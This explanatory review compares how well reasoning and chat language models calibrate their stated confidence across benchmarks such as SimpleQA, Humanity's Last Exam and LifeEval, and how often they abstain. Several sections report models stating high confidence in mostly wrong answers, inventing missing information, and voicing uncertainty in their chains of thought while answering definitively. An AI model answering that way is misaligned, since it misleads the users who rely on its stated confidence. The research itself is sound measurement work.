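Zeng and colleagues also measured how well low confidence picks out wrong answers, using AUPRC-N, the area under the precision-recall curve when errors are the target. On AIME, the distilled model scored much further above chance than Qwen2.5-32B, the chat model, although its raw score was lower (0.753 against 0.959). Random confidence gets an AUPRC-N equal to the share of wrong answers, which was 90% for Qwen2.5-32B and 34% for the distilled model. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the distilled model's remaining errors are harder to spot, but its lower score mostly reflects that it makes fewer mistakes.

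Mathematics should plausibly benefit more than factual recall, because working through a problem can reveal something about the answer, such as that two methods disagree, while spending longer trying to remember a date reveals much less. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after answering, and found the largest improvements on mathematics. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that confidence on TriviaQA changed little between the two points. But working through a problem can also make a model falsely certain. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE on logic problems rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

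### Factual questions

On SimpleQA, the order changes, and the distilled model is worse calibrated than the chat model. R1-Distill-32B had an ECE of 0.702, against 0.623 for Qwen2.5-32B. Both figures are very poor, because the models usually stated confidence above 70% but answered only about one question in fifteen correctly. Skywork, at 0.624, was level with the chat model. Zeng and colleagues describe a U-shaped path, in which distillation damages calibration on factual questions and reinforcement learning partly repairs it. That fits the 32B models well but not the 14B ones. DeepCoder's ECE was 0.705, only slightly below the distilled model's 0.719 and well above the chat model's 0.625.

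DeepSeek-R1 did better than its chat counterpart, V3, on both factual sets, with an ECE of 0.324 on SimpleQA against V3's 0.515. R1's greater knowledge explains part of the difference. On the factual questions that both models attempted, R1's accuracy was 7 points higher but its ECE was 18 points lower (0.317 against 0.496), so it must also have stated lower confidence. R1's advantage on SimpleQA depends on the prompt, however. With a self-reflection prompt, its ECE rose to 0.551, slightly worse than V3's 0.500, so it is not safe to conclude that large reasoning models avoid the problem.

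Where reasoning models do worse, their level of confidence is off, but they still rank their answers by confidence about as well as chat models do. On SimpleQA, every reasoning model's AUROC was within about 0.01 of its chat counterpart's. On FreshQA, every reasoning model ranked its answers slightly better than its chat counterpart did, even where its ECE was worse.

### Fewer answers of "I don't know"

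The chat models often declined to answer factual questions, and the reasoning models hardly ever did. SimpleQA and FreshQA together have about 4,900 questions. These are the numbers that each type of model left unattempted:

| Size | Chat | Distilled | With RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | none tested | 81 |

The 32B chat model declined about half of the questions. Most of these refusals were sensible, judging by how related models performed. When R1-Distill-32B answered questions that the chat model had declined, it was right 3.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.717. That implies a stated confidence of about 75% on answers that were nearly always wrong. DeepSeek-R1 got 11.4% of the extra questions it answered right, with an ECE of 0.371.

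The prompt asked for a best guess and didn't offer the option of declining, so the reasoning models arguably followed the instructions more closely by guessing. A model that guesses and states 4% confidence is honest, but the small reasoning models stated high confidence in their guesses.

One possible cause is that DeepSeek built its distilled Qwen models on base models, which hadn't had the chat training that teaches a model to decline. Zeng and colleagues checked this with two reasoning models trained from chat models. OpenThinker2-32B left 43 questions unattempted, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B left 78, compared with 1,107 for the Llama chat model. Reasoning training evidently makes a model decline far less often, even when chat training had taught it to decline.

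Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with different questions in *AbstentionBench*. They collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. For example, a user may ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, both fine-tuned on reasoning traces, abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from.

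The drop also appeared on mathematics and science problems with essential information removed, which are similar to the problems these models were trained on. The models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention and was right on only 88% of a hand-checked sample, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers also capped the chain of thought at 4,000 tokens, which is rather short for these models.

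The benchmark includes a comparison of released versions of Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after training on human preferences and after RLVR. The two earlier stages mostly raised abstention, and RLVR lowered it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers discourages models from handling uncertain questions properly.

Reasoning models often notice when a question can't be answered. Their chains of thought contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers did, but they still answered definitively. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but don't say when it isn't.

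Unlike unanswerable questions, SimpleQA's questions all have answers, though the model may not know them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to SimpleQA, with 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The effect of thinking depended on the model. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with thinking on, especially when the question was about something obscure but real, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

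Results from tests with images and video are also mixed. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which uses questions about videos, thinking raised abstention by 4 to 13 percentage points in one pair of models and lowered it in another. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that thinking prompts helped the smallest models slightly but made models of 8 to 32 billion parameters abstain less reliably.

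Developers can train reasoning models to decline questions they can't answer. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, tested abstention on a verified version of SimpleQA with high-effort thinking. Most of the open comparison models, and two of three frontier models, guessed at nearly every question they couldn't answer, while all six Jais 3 models mostly declined. Reasoning models therefore seem to stop saying "I don't know" because of how they are commonly trained now, not as an unavoidable effect of long reasoning.

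### The same two models on TriviaQA and SimpleQA

Yoon et al. and Zeng et al. both compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The distilled model's ECE was far lower on TriviaQA (0.042 against 0.129) but higher on SimpleQA (0.702 against 0.623). The models are the same, so the difference must come from the questions, the prompts or the scoring.

**Scoring only attempted questions.** The chat model declined about half of the factual questions in the Zeng tests, and those were the ones it was least likely to get right. The distilled model answered nearly all of the factual questions, and all its answers counted towards its ECE. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) shows how much declining can change a score. After Qwen3-8B was trained with a reward that made it more willing to abstain, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, another factual set. Its accuracy on the questions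 it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, although it got slightly fewer right overall.

Zeng and colleagues provide a direct check, because they also scored the models on questions that both had attempted. These results combine SimpleQA and FreshQA:

| Size | Measure | Chat | Distilled | With RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | accuracy | 12.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 14B | ECE | 0.598 | 0.692 | 0.684 |
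| 32B | accuracy | 17.4% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| 32B | ECE | 0.591 | 0.640 | 0.600 |

At 32B, the chat model and the distilled model were equally accurate on the questions both attempted, but the distilled model's ECE was still 0.049 higher. Selection therefore explains only part of the reversal. The distilled model's attempts divide about equally between these shared questions (ECE 0.640) and those the chat model declined (0.717), so its combined ECE is roughly 0.68, about 0.09 above the chat model's. The declined questions account for a little under half of that gap. At 14B, the chat model declined far fewer questions, and nearly all of the gap remains on the shared ones.

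This scoring rule also arguably favors the distilled model, because ECE leaves out "I don't know" responses, which express very low confidence. If each refusal counted as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, the 32B chat model's combined ECE would fall from about 0.59 to about 0.3, because half of its responses would have no calibration error. The distilled model's ECE would hardly change. A user who wants to know when to trust a model would probably prefer this way of counting.

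The two models answered about 72% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA questions. Harder questions make most models more overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions at four levels of difficulty and found that overconfidence grew with each level, while models tended to be underconfident on easy questions.

But that pattern raises both models' ECE and doesn't by itself change their order. The order changes only if the distilled model's confidence falls by less than the chat model's as the questions get harder. This is possible, since R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated confidence below 55% even on TriviaQA. But the results at intermediate difficulty don't fit this explanation very well. On NonambigQA, where both models got about half the questions right, Yoon and colleagues found an advantage of 0.102 for the distilled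 model, slightly more than the 0.087 on TriviaQA. On FreshQA, where both got about 36% right, Zeng and colleagues found a disadvantage of 0.045. Difficulty alone would have to reverse the order between 50% and 36% accuracy, after having no such effect between 72% and 50%.

In the Yoon benchmark's main test, models stated their confidence by choosing one of ten labelled ranges, while in the Zeng tests they wrote a number. When Yoon and colleagues also tested plain numbers, that change alone removed nearly all of the distilled model's advantage on TriviaQA, whose questions are far easier than SimpleQA's.

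None of the three Zeng prompts used labelled ranges, and the distilled model did worse than the chat model on SimpleQA with all of them. Writing a probability between 0 and 1 made little difference, with an ECE of 0.700 for the distilled model and 0.614 for the chat model. Self-reflection widened the gap by lowering the chat model's ECE to 0.506 and raising the distilled model's to 0.725.

The prompt format is therefore the most convincing of the three explanations. When the models give their confidence as a plain number, they are about equally well calibrated on easy trivia. The distilled model falls behind on harder questions, where refusals also improve the chat model's score. This explanation still relies on comparing separate experiments. Running SimpleQA with the ten labelled ranges would show whether the distilled model's advantage returns.

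### A study that reported only minor differences

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared the two types of model on four sets of short factual questions. They concluded that chat and reasoning models behave very similarly, and suggested that such questions need too little multi-step reasoning to separate them. Their averages for stated confidence show larger differences than that conclusion implies:

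| Dataset | ECE, chat | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, chat | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Natural Questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| PopQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The ECE gaps of 0.11 or 0.12 on the last three datasets are larger than the gap Zeng and colleagues found on SimpleQA at 32B. The conclusion of "minor differences" makes more sense for the study as a whole, which covered ten ways of estimating confidence and mainly examined whether confidence stays stable when the wording of a prompt or answer changes.

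However, the comparison is a poor test of reasoning training. The only reasoning models were Ministral 8B and 14B, while the chat models came from several families and had between 7 and 123 billion parameters. The reasoning models may simply have had less of the knowledge needed to answer the questions. The prompts also asked for the answer alone or in as few words as possible, which is an odd way to test models trained to write at length.

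Still, the reasoning models ranked their answers better but had a worse ECE on all four datasets. Yoon and colleagues found much the same on NonambigQA with plain numbers, as did Zeng and colleagues for the small distilled models on FreshQA. So on short factual questions, reasoning training can make confidence more informative but leave it even further above accuracy. This helps someone who only needs to know which answers to check first, but not someone who reads a stated 80% as an 80% chance of being correct.

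### Questions about images

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, ran a similar comparison on models that accept images. OpenAI's o3, which can use images within its chain of thought, was the best calibrated model on nearly every task. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, o3 and the chat model GPT-4.1 had similar accuracy (50.0% and 47.9%), but o3's ECE was half as large (0.242 against 0.485). OpenAI's o1, which reasons mainly in text, had an ECE of 0.474 on MathVista, hardly better than GPT-4.1's.

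The two OpenAI reasoning models differ from GPT-4.1 in more than their reasoning training. The Thinking and Instruct versions of Kimi-VL, a small open model, allow a closer comparison. The Thinking version had a lower ECE than the Instruct version on MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with images (0.433 against 0.492). On Visual SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, its ECE was higher (0.476 against 0.421), although it was 4 points more accurate.

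## How do o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini and Claude compare with chat models?

Large reasoning models are usually better calibrated than chat models, but they vary a great deal. On a very hard exam, OpenAI's o1 was nearly as overconfident as the chat model GPT-4o, while o3, released four months later, was much less overconfident. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the most closely matched pair of large models, and R1, the reasoning model, is better calibrated on five of six question sets. But on one of those sets, R1 could often calculate the right confidence from published figures it had memorized.

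### OpenAI's reasoning models on very hard and very easy questions

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. It covers mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Models give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The benchmark uses a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

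$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b)^2}$$

With the same bins, RMS calibration error is never lower than ECE, and it gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. HLE results are usually reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

The first large reasoning models were only a little better calibrated than chat models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors of 89% for GPT-4o and 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both chat models, compared with 83% for o1 and 73% for DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models.

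All of these errors are very large, partly because of how the organizers chose the questions. They kept a question only if several frontier models of the time got it wrong or, if it was multiple-choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, which makes the models used in it look more overconfident than they are. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets some questions wrong, and on a set of only those questions its accuracy is zero while its confidence is not. o3 didn't exist yet when the organizers ran the filter, so the questions weren't chosen for its mistakes, which gives it some advantage over the older models.

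*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) compared four OpenAI reasoning models on HLE and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that all four nearly always get right. The models had to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and o3-mini graded the answers for correctness.

| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE mean confidence | HLE error | HLE error with random confidence | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K mean confidence | GSM8K error |
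|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |

o1 stated 93% confidence on average and was right 8% of the time. o3 stated 55% and was right 20% of the time, so it was still overconfident by about 35 points, but far less so than o1. Its accuracy was only 12 points higher than o1's, so most of the improvement came from stating lower confidence.

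### Was o3 better than random numbers?

On a hard exam, a model can improve its calibration just by stating lower confidence. To test for this, Han and colleagues kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. A model with useful confidence should easily beat these numbers, since they contain no information about the answers.

o3 had an error of 34, and random numbers gave 36, which is not a significant difference. The other three models did much worse than random. o1's error was 83, against 45 for random numbers, because o1 was almost always sure of itself and almost always wrong.

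The random baseline differs between models because it depends on accuracy. If confidence is uniformly random and accuracy is $a$ in every bin, the RMS error should be

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+\left(\tfrac12-a\right)^2}.$$

The first term is the variance of a random number between 0 and 1. The second is the squared difference between accuracy and 0.5, the mean of that random number. The baseline is therefore lowest for a model that gets half the questions right.

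This formula gives 41 with o3's accuracy, not the published 36, and 51 with o1's, not 45. Some of the models' own published errors are also too low. An RMS error can't be smaller than mean confidence minus accuracy. For o1 that difference is 85, but its published error is 83. The scoring code probably leaves some answers out. Since the same code scored both o3 and its random baseline, the comparison between them should still be roughly right, but small differences in HLE calibration error don't mean much.

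o3 spread its confidence almost evenly over the whole scale. When the researchers sorted its answers into ten bins, they saw no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy. So on HLE, a user could not have relied on o3's confidence to find its correct answers, even though its average confidence was more realistic than o1's. Han and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have measured this directly.

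On GSM8K, o3 had the opposite problem. It was right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of 84%, while the other three models stated 99% or 100%. Its RMS error of 24 is nearly twice the average gap of 13 points, because a minority of its correct answers had very low confidence. (A small change to the prompt removed many of these low scores.)

o3's confidence did reflect difficulty to some extent, averaging 29 points lower on HLE than on GSM8K. The difference was 22 points for o4-mini, 7 for o1 and 4 for o3-mini. But accuracy was at least 76 points lower on HLE for every model, so even o3's confidence fell far too little.

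### Newer commercial models

Models have become much more accurate on HLE since then, but many are still badly calibrated. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late November 2026, the top-ranked model got 54.8% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 39. Some well-known models from 2026 did worse.

The last column below shows the error a model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, which is the share of answers it got wrong.

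| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was nearly six times as accurate as o1, and its calibration error was much lower. But its error was still close to what it would have been if the model had always claimed certainty, so most of its improvement over o1 could have come from getting more answers right. The errors of GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were further from what constant certainty would have produced, so these models must have stated lower confidence on many questions.

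o3 ranked twentieth for accuracy in November 2026 but still had the second-lowest calibration error on the whole leaderboard. The lowest was 20, for the second-ranked model, which had an accuracy of 46.5%. That is clearly better than random confidence, which would give about 29 at this accuracy according to the formula above. It is also less than half the error of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has almost exactly the same accuracy. Developers can evidently build models that are equally good at these questions and very different at judging their answers.

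Some of the remaining error may come from mistakes in the exam's answer key. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 FutureHouse investigation suggested that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that confidently gives the right answer to a question with an incorrect official answer is marked wrong and looks overconfident. The HLE team partly replicated the finding and now maintains a regularly corrected version of the exam. But these mistakes can't explain why two models with the same accuracy have errors of 20 and 51.

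The leaderboard figures show how overconfident these models are, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning training because they don't compare matched reasoning and chat models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares a reasoning model with a chat model from the same generation, but it reports wrong answers rather than stated confidence. On SimpleQA without web access, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking got 55% of questions right and 40% wrong, leaving about 5% unanswered. The chat model gpt-5-main got 46% right and 47% wrong, leaving about 7% unanswered. The reasoning model declined slightly less often, so its lower error rate came from answering more questions correctly.

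The smaller models changed more. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, so it guessed at almost everything, like the small reasoning models that Zeng and colleagues tested. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left about half of the questions unanswered. OpenAI had therefore trained a small reasoning model to decline many questions it would otherwise have got wrong, with almost no loss of correct answers. On AbstentionBench, the set of questions that a model should not answer definitively, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, and o3 in 44%.

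### Overconfidence in four reasoning models

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They used five datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), five subjects from MMLU, StrategyQA (questions that need several implicit steps), GPQA and SimpleQA. They tried four prompts with each model, including one that asked for five guesses. They always requested confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

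All four models were generally overconfident. They typically stated confidence above 85%, in steps of five points, even when wrong. Xiong and colleagues saw much the same pattern in chat models in 2023.

The models all had a low expected calibration error (ECE) on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, but they got more than 90% of those questions right, so constant high confidence would also give a low ECE. On StrategyQA and GPQA, accuracy was about 10 to 20 points lower and calibration was worse. On SimpleQA, every model got fewer than 40% of the questions right, and calibration was very poor.

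Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated overall, followed by DeepSeek-R1, although R1 did better than Claude on StrategyQA and GPQA. Gemini and o3-mini were the worst, with very similar results. Claude was also the most accurate, by about 2 percentage points over R1 and more than 4 over o3-mini, but those leads are too small to explain much of the difference in calibration.

Mei and colleagues also calculated the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the datasets. If a model's confidence stays at $c$ while its accuracy $a$ varies between datasets, its ECE is $c-a$ and the correlation is exactly −1. Gemini's correlation rounded to −1, and those of R1 and o3-mini were close. Claude's was −0.69, which the researchers take as a sign that its confidence adapted better to hard questions.

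This evidence is rather weak because each correlation is based on only five datasets. A correlation also doesn't measure how far confidence moves. If a model lowered its confidence by exactly half of every drop in accuracy, the correlation would still be −1, even though the model's ECE would grow much more slowly than Gemini's apparently did.

The study shows that these reasoning models are overconfident, but it tested no chat models, so it doesn't show which kind is more overconfident. The paper compares its results with those of GPT-4 before RLHF, which was a base model rather than a chat model. It gives GPT-4's ECE on part of MMLU as 0.7 and describes this as lower than any of the reasoning models' scores. An ECE of 0.7 would mean very poor calibration, so the figure is probably a misprint, perhaps for 0.7%.

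Its findings are therefore compatible with the advantage that Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues measured. The paper also reports that longer thinking and asking models to criticize their own reasoning had mixed effects.

### Predicting when people will die

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* classes five models as reasoning models and six as chat models, and compares the two groups. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. Across six question sets, the 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

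LifeEval, one of the question sets, is designed to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. For example, a question might state that an American man has lived to at least 25 and ask how old he will be when he dies. The model gives a single age and the probability that it is within 5 years of the true age. Other questions change the sex, the starting age or the allowed error, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A guess is almost certain to be right if it is about an 80-year-old and may miss by 20 years, but probably wrong if it is about a newborn and must be within 1 year.

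For each guess, the researchers calculated the true probability of success from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a person of the given sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The probability that someone who has reached age $a$ dies within $r$ years of the guess $k$ is

$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}\Bigl(\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)\Bigr)\,q_i.$$

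The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and the sum adds up the chances of dying at each age in the range. On most benchmarks, an answer is either right or wrong, so researchers need many answers to estimate whether 60% was a reasonable confidence. In LifeEval, they can check every stated probability against the true one. (They had originally planned to score each answer as right or wrong, and the paper lists this as a change from the preregistration.)

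Reasoning and chat models were also nearly equal in accuracy on LifeEval, so higher accuracy can't explain a large difference in calibration. The reasoning models' guesses had an average success probability of 54.2% and the chat models' 52.8%, while the best possible guesses would have reached 56.8%.

The reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Stated confidence correlated with true probability at an average of 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

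| Model | Group in the study | ECE | Mean confidence | Confidence in multiples of 5% | Difficulty slope | Strong signs of recalled life tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 0.040 | 53% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 0.063 | 50% | 99% | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.031 | 57% | 29% | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.025 | 53% | 18% | 0.09 | 71.0% |
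| o3 | reasoning | 0.029 | 54% | 70% | 0.19 | 50.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 0.267 | 80% | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.124 | 64% | 100% | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 0.098 | 64% | 49% | 0.19 | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | chat | 0.085 | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 0.185 | 72% | 99.5% | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 0.142 | 60% | 100% | 0.94 | 9.9% |

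The difficulty slope measures how much a model's overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. If the best possible chance of success falls by 10 percentage points, a model with a slope of 1 becomes 10 points more overconfident, because it doesn't lower its confidence at all. A model with a slope of 0 lowers its confidence by the full 10 points. The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its confidence almost perfectly, while Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of 1.00, hardly adjusted it.

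Across all 11 models, stated confidence was too high when answers had to be within 1 year (34%, when it should have been about 10%) and too low when they had 20 years of leeway (81%, when it should have been 92%).

### Which of these models were really reasoning?

The study's two groups differ in more than reasoning training. Claude Haiku 3 and the two Llama models date from 2024 and are weaker than every model in the reasoning group. Excluding these three models lowers the chat models' average ECE from 0.150 to 0.102, still nearly three times the reasoning models' average.

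The study may also have put some models in the wrong group. A long chain of thought helps a lot on another of its question sets, LSAT-AR, which has logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right, and so did Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model. The other five chat models got 29% to 38%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which count as reasoning models, got only 42% and 45%.

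Both Claude Sonnet models are hybrids, and their scores suggest that extended thinking was off. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost certainly thinking. Regrouping the models on that basis gives an average LifeEval ECE of 0.046 for the four that were thinking and 0.129 for the other seven, a smaller gap than under the original grouping.

With thinking off, the two Claude Sonnet models were well calibrated on LifeEval after writing only a short explanation, so long thinking is not necessary for good calibration on this task. Their reasoning training may have helped even with thinking off, or they may be better models than Claude Haiku 3. The study can't separate these explanations.

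DeepSeek-V3 and R1 make a much cleaner comparison, since DeepSeek trained them from the same base model. Their guesses were about equally good (53.3% and 54.4%), but V3 had an ECE of 0.124 and R1 only 0.031. V3's difficulty slope was 0.78 and R1's was 0.05.

### Calculated confidence

R1 may have done so well partly because it recalled the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the explanations for specific actuarial values, and it found strong evidence of them in 71.5% of R1's answers and 0.7% of V3's. A model that recalls these values can add up the share of deaths between 75 and 85 and state the total as its confidence. V3 apparently didn't do this, even though it has the same base model. This skill is quite different from judging whether a recalled date is correct or a proof contains a mistake.

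Calculation, rather than a finer sense of uncertainty, also seems to explain why reasoning models rounded less than chat models. On LifeEval, reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 61% of their answers and chat models in 91%. The only models that rounded less than 90% of the time were R1, the two Gemini models and o3, the same four that most often showed strong signs of recalling the tables. On HaluEval, another of the question sets, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded at least 99% of the time. There, the models had no table to calculate from, and they had to state their confidence in a ready-made answer without being asked to reason.

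The researchers recalculated the results using only answers that showed no sign of the model recalling the tables. R1's ECE stayed low at 0.034, and V3's was 0.130. But only 45 of R1's answers remained, compared with 709 of V3's, and the two sets of answers weren't to the same questions. The check is more convincing for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had an ECE of 0.037 on its 692 remaining answers. So good calibration on LifeEval doesn't depend on remembering the tables, though R1's very large lead over V3 might depend on it.

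### The other five question sets

The advantage of the reasoning models is much smaller on most of the study's other questions. These are the average ECEs for the original groups, calculated from the study's rounded scores, and the scores of the DeepSeek pair:

| Question set | Reasoning models | Chat models | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
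| SciQ (science questions) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| HaluEval (judging given answers) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The groups are nearly level on SciQ and SAT-EN and close on BoolQ. The large gap on LSAT-AR comes with a very large difference in accuracy. That gap is based on 86 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those that all 11 models answered in a usable form.

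On HaluEval, accuracy can't differ, since every model judged the same answers, about half of which were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 had a large effect on the reasoning group's average ECE. It stated 96% confidence on average and had an ECE of 0.45, the worst of all 11 models, while the other four reasoning models averaged 0.08. The prompt told each model that the answer was its own earlier answer, and Sonnet 4 seems to have relied on that almost completely. Sonnet 3.7 stated an average confidence of only 60%. If Sonnet 4 did indeed run without extended thinking, its result isn't evidence about models that think at length.

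R1 was better calibrated than V3 on every set except BoolQ, where they were about equal. On SAT-EN and SciQ, the two models were almost equally accurate, but V3 was seriously underconfident. It got 95% of the SAT-EN questions right and stated only 73% confidence on average, while R1 got 94% right and stated 87%. R1's higher confidence made it better calibrated on these easy questions, but its better calibration on LifeEval came partly from being less confident than V3.

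V3's underconfidence may come partly from the format of the multiple-choice sets, which required models to give a probability for every option. This may encourage them to assign some probability to options they have already ruled out.

o3's results match what Han and colleagues found on GSM8K. It got 98% of the SAT-EN questions right but stated an average confidence of 76%, and its confidence was also about 15 points below its accuracy on SciQ and LSAT-AR. It had the lowest ECE of any model on BoolQ (0.04) and HaluEval (0.02), where accuracy was lower. o3 seems to state lower confidence than other models on most kinds of questions, which makes it look well calibrated on hard questions and poorly calibrated on easy ones. This isn't typical of reasoning models. On the logic puzzles, R1 was about as accurate as o3 but stated an average confidence of 99.7%, against o3's 82%.

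## How much of the gain is only higher accuracy?

Higher accuracy accounts for most of the gain in calibration on mathematics, science and logic problems. Reasoning models get far more of these problems right than chat models do, and that alone would reduce calibration error even if stated confidence stayed the same. On some other questions, reasoning models state lower confidence than chat models even when the two are equally accurate, so higher accuracy can't explain that difference.

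### A model that always states 90%

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. All its answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is the difference between 0.9 and its accuracy $a$. Its Brier score is $0.81-0.8a$.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 97% | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

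If a model always states 90% confidence, training that raises its accuracy from 30% to 80% would cut its ECE from 0.60 to 0.10, but its stated confidence would still be useless for finding mistakes. Real models vary their confidence more than this, but many state 80% or more nearly all the time, so the same largely applies to them.

### Working out mean confidence from accuracy and ECE

The obvious check is to see whether mean confidence changed. Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues list accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence, but the first two numbers put limits on the third. Mean confidence minus accuracy is the weighted sum of the gaps in the bins, and the size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes:

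$$\bigl|\mathrm{conf}-\mathrm{acc}\bigr|=\Bigl|\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)\Bigr|\;\le\;\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b\bigr|=\mathrm{ECE}$$

Mean confidence therefore differs from accuracy by at most the ECE. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) proves a general version of this bound for any classifier that outputs a confidence.

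If a model is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps have the same sign and mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE exactly. That is an assumption, because ECE doesn't record the direction of the gaps. As *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out, one ECE can contain both overconfidence and underconfidence. If underconfident bins contribute an amount $U$ to the ECE, then

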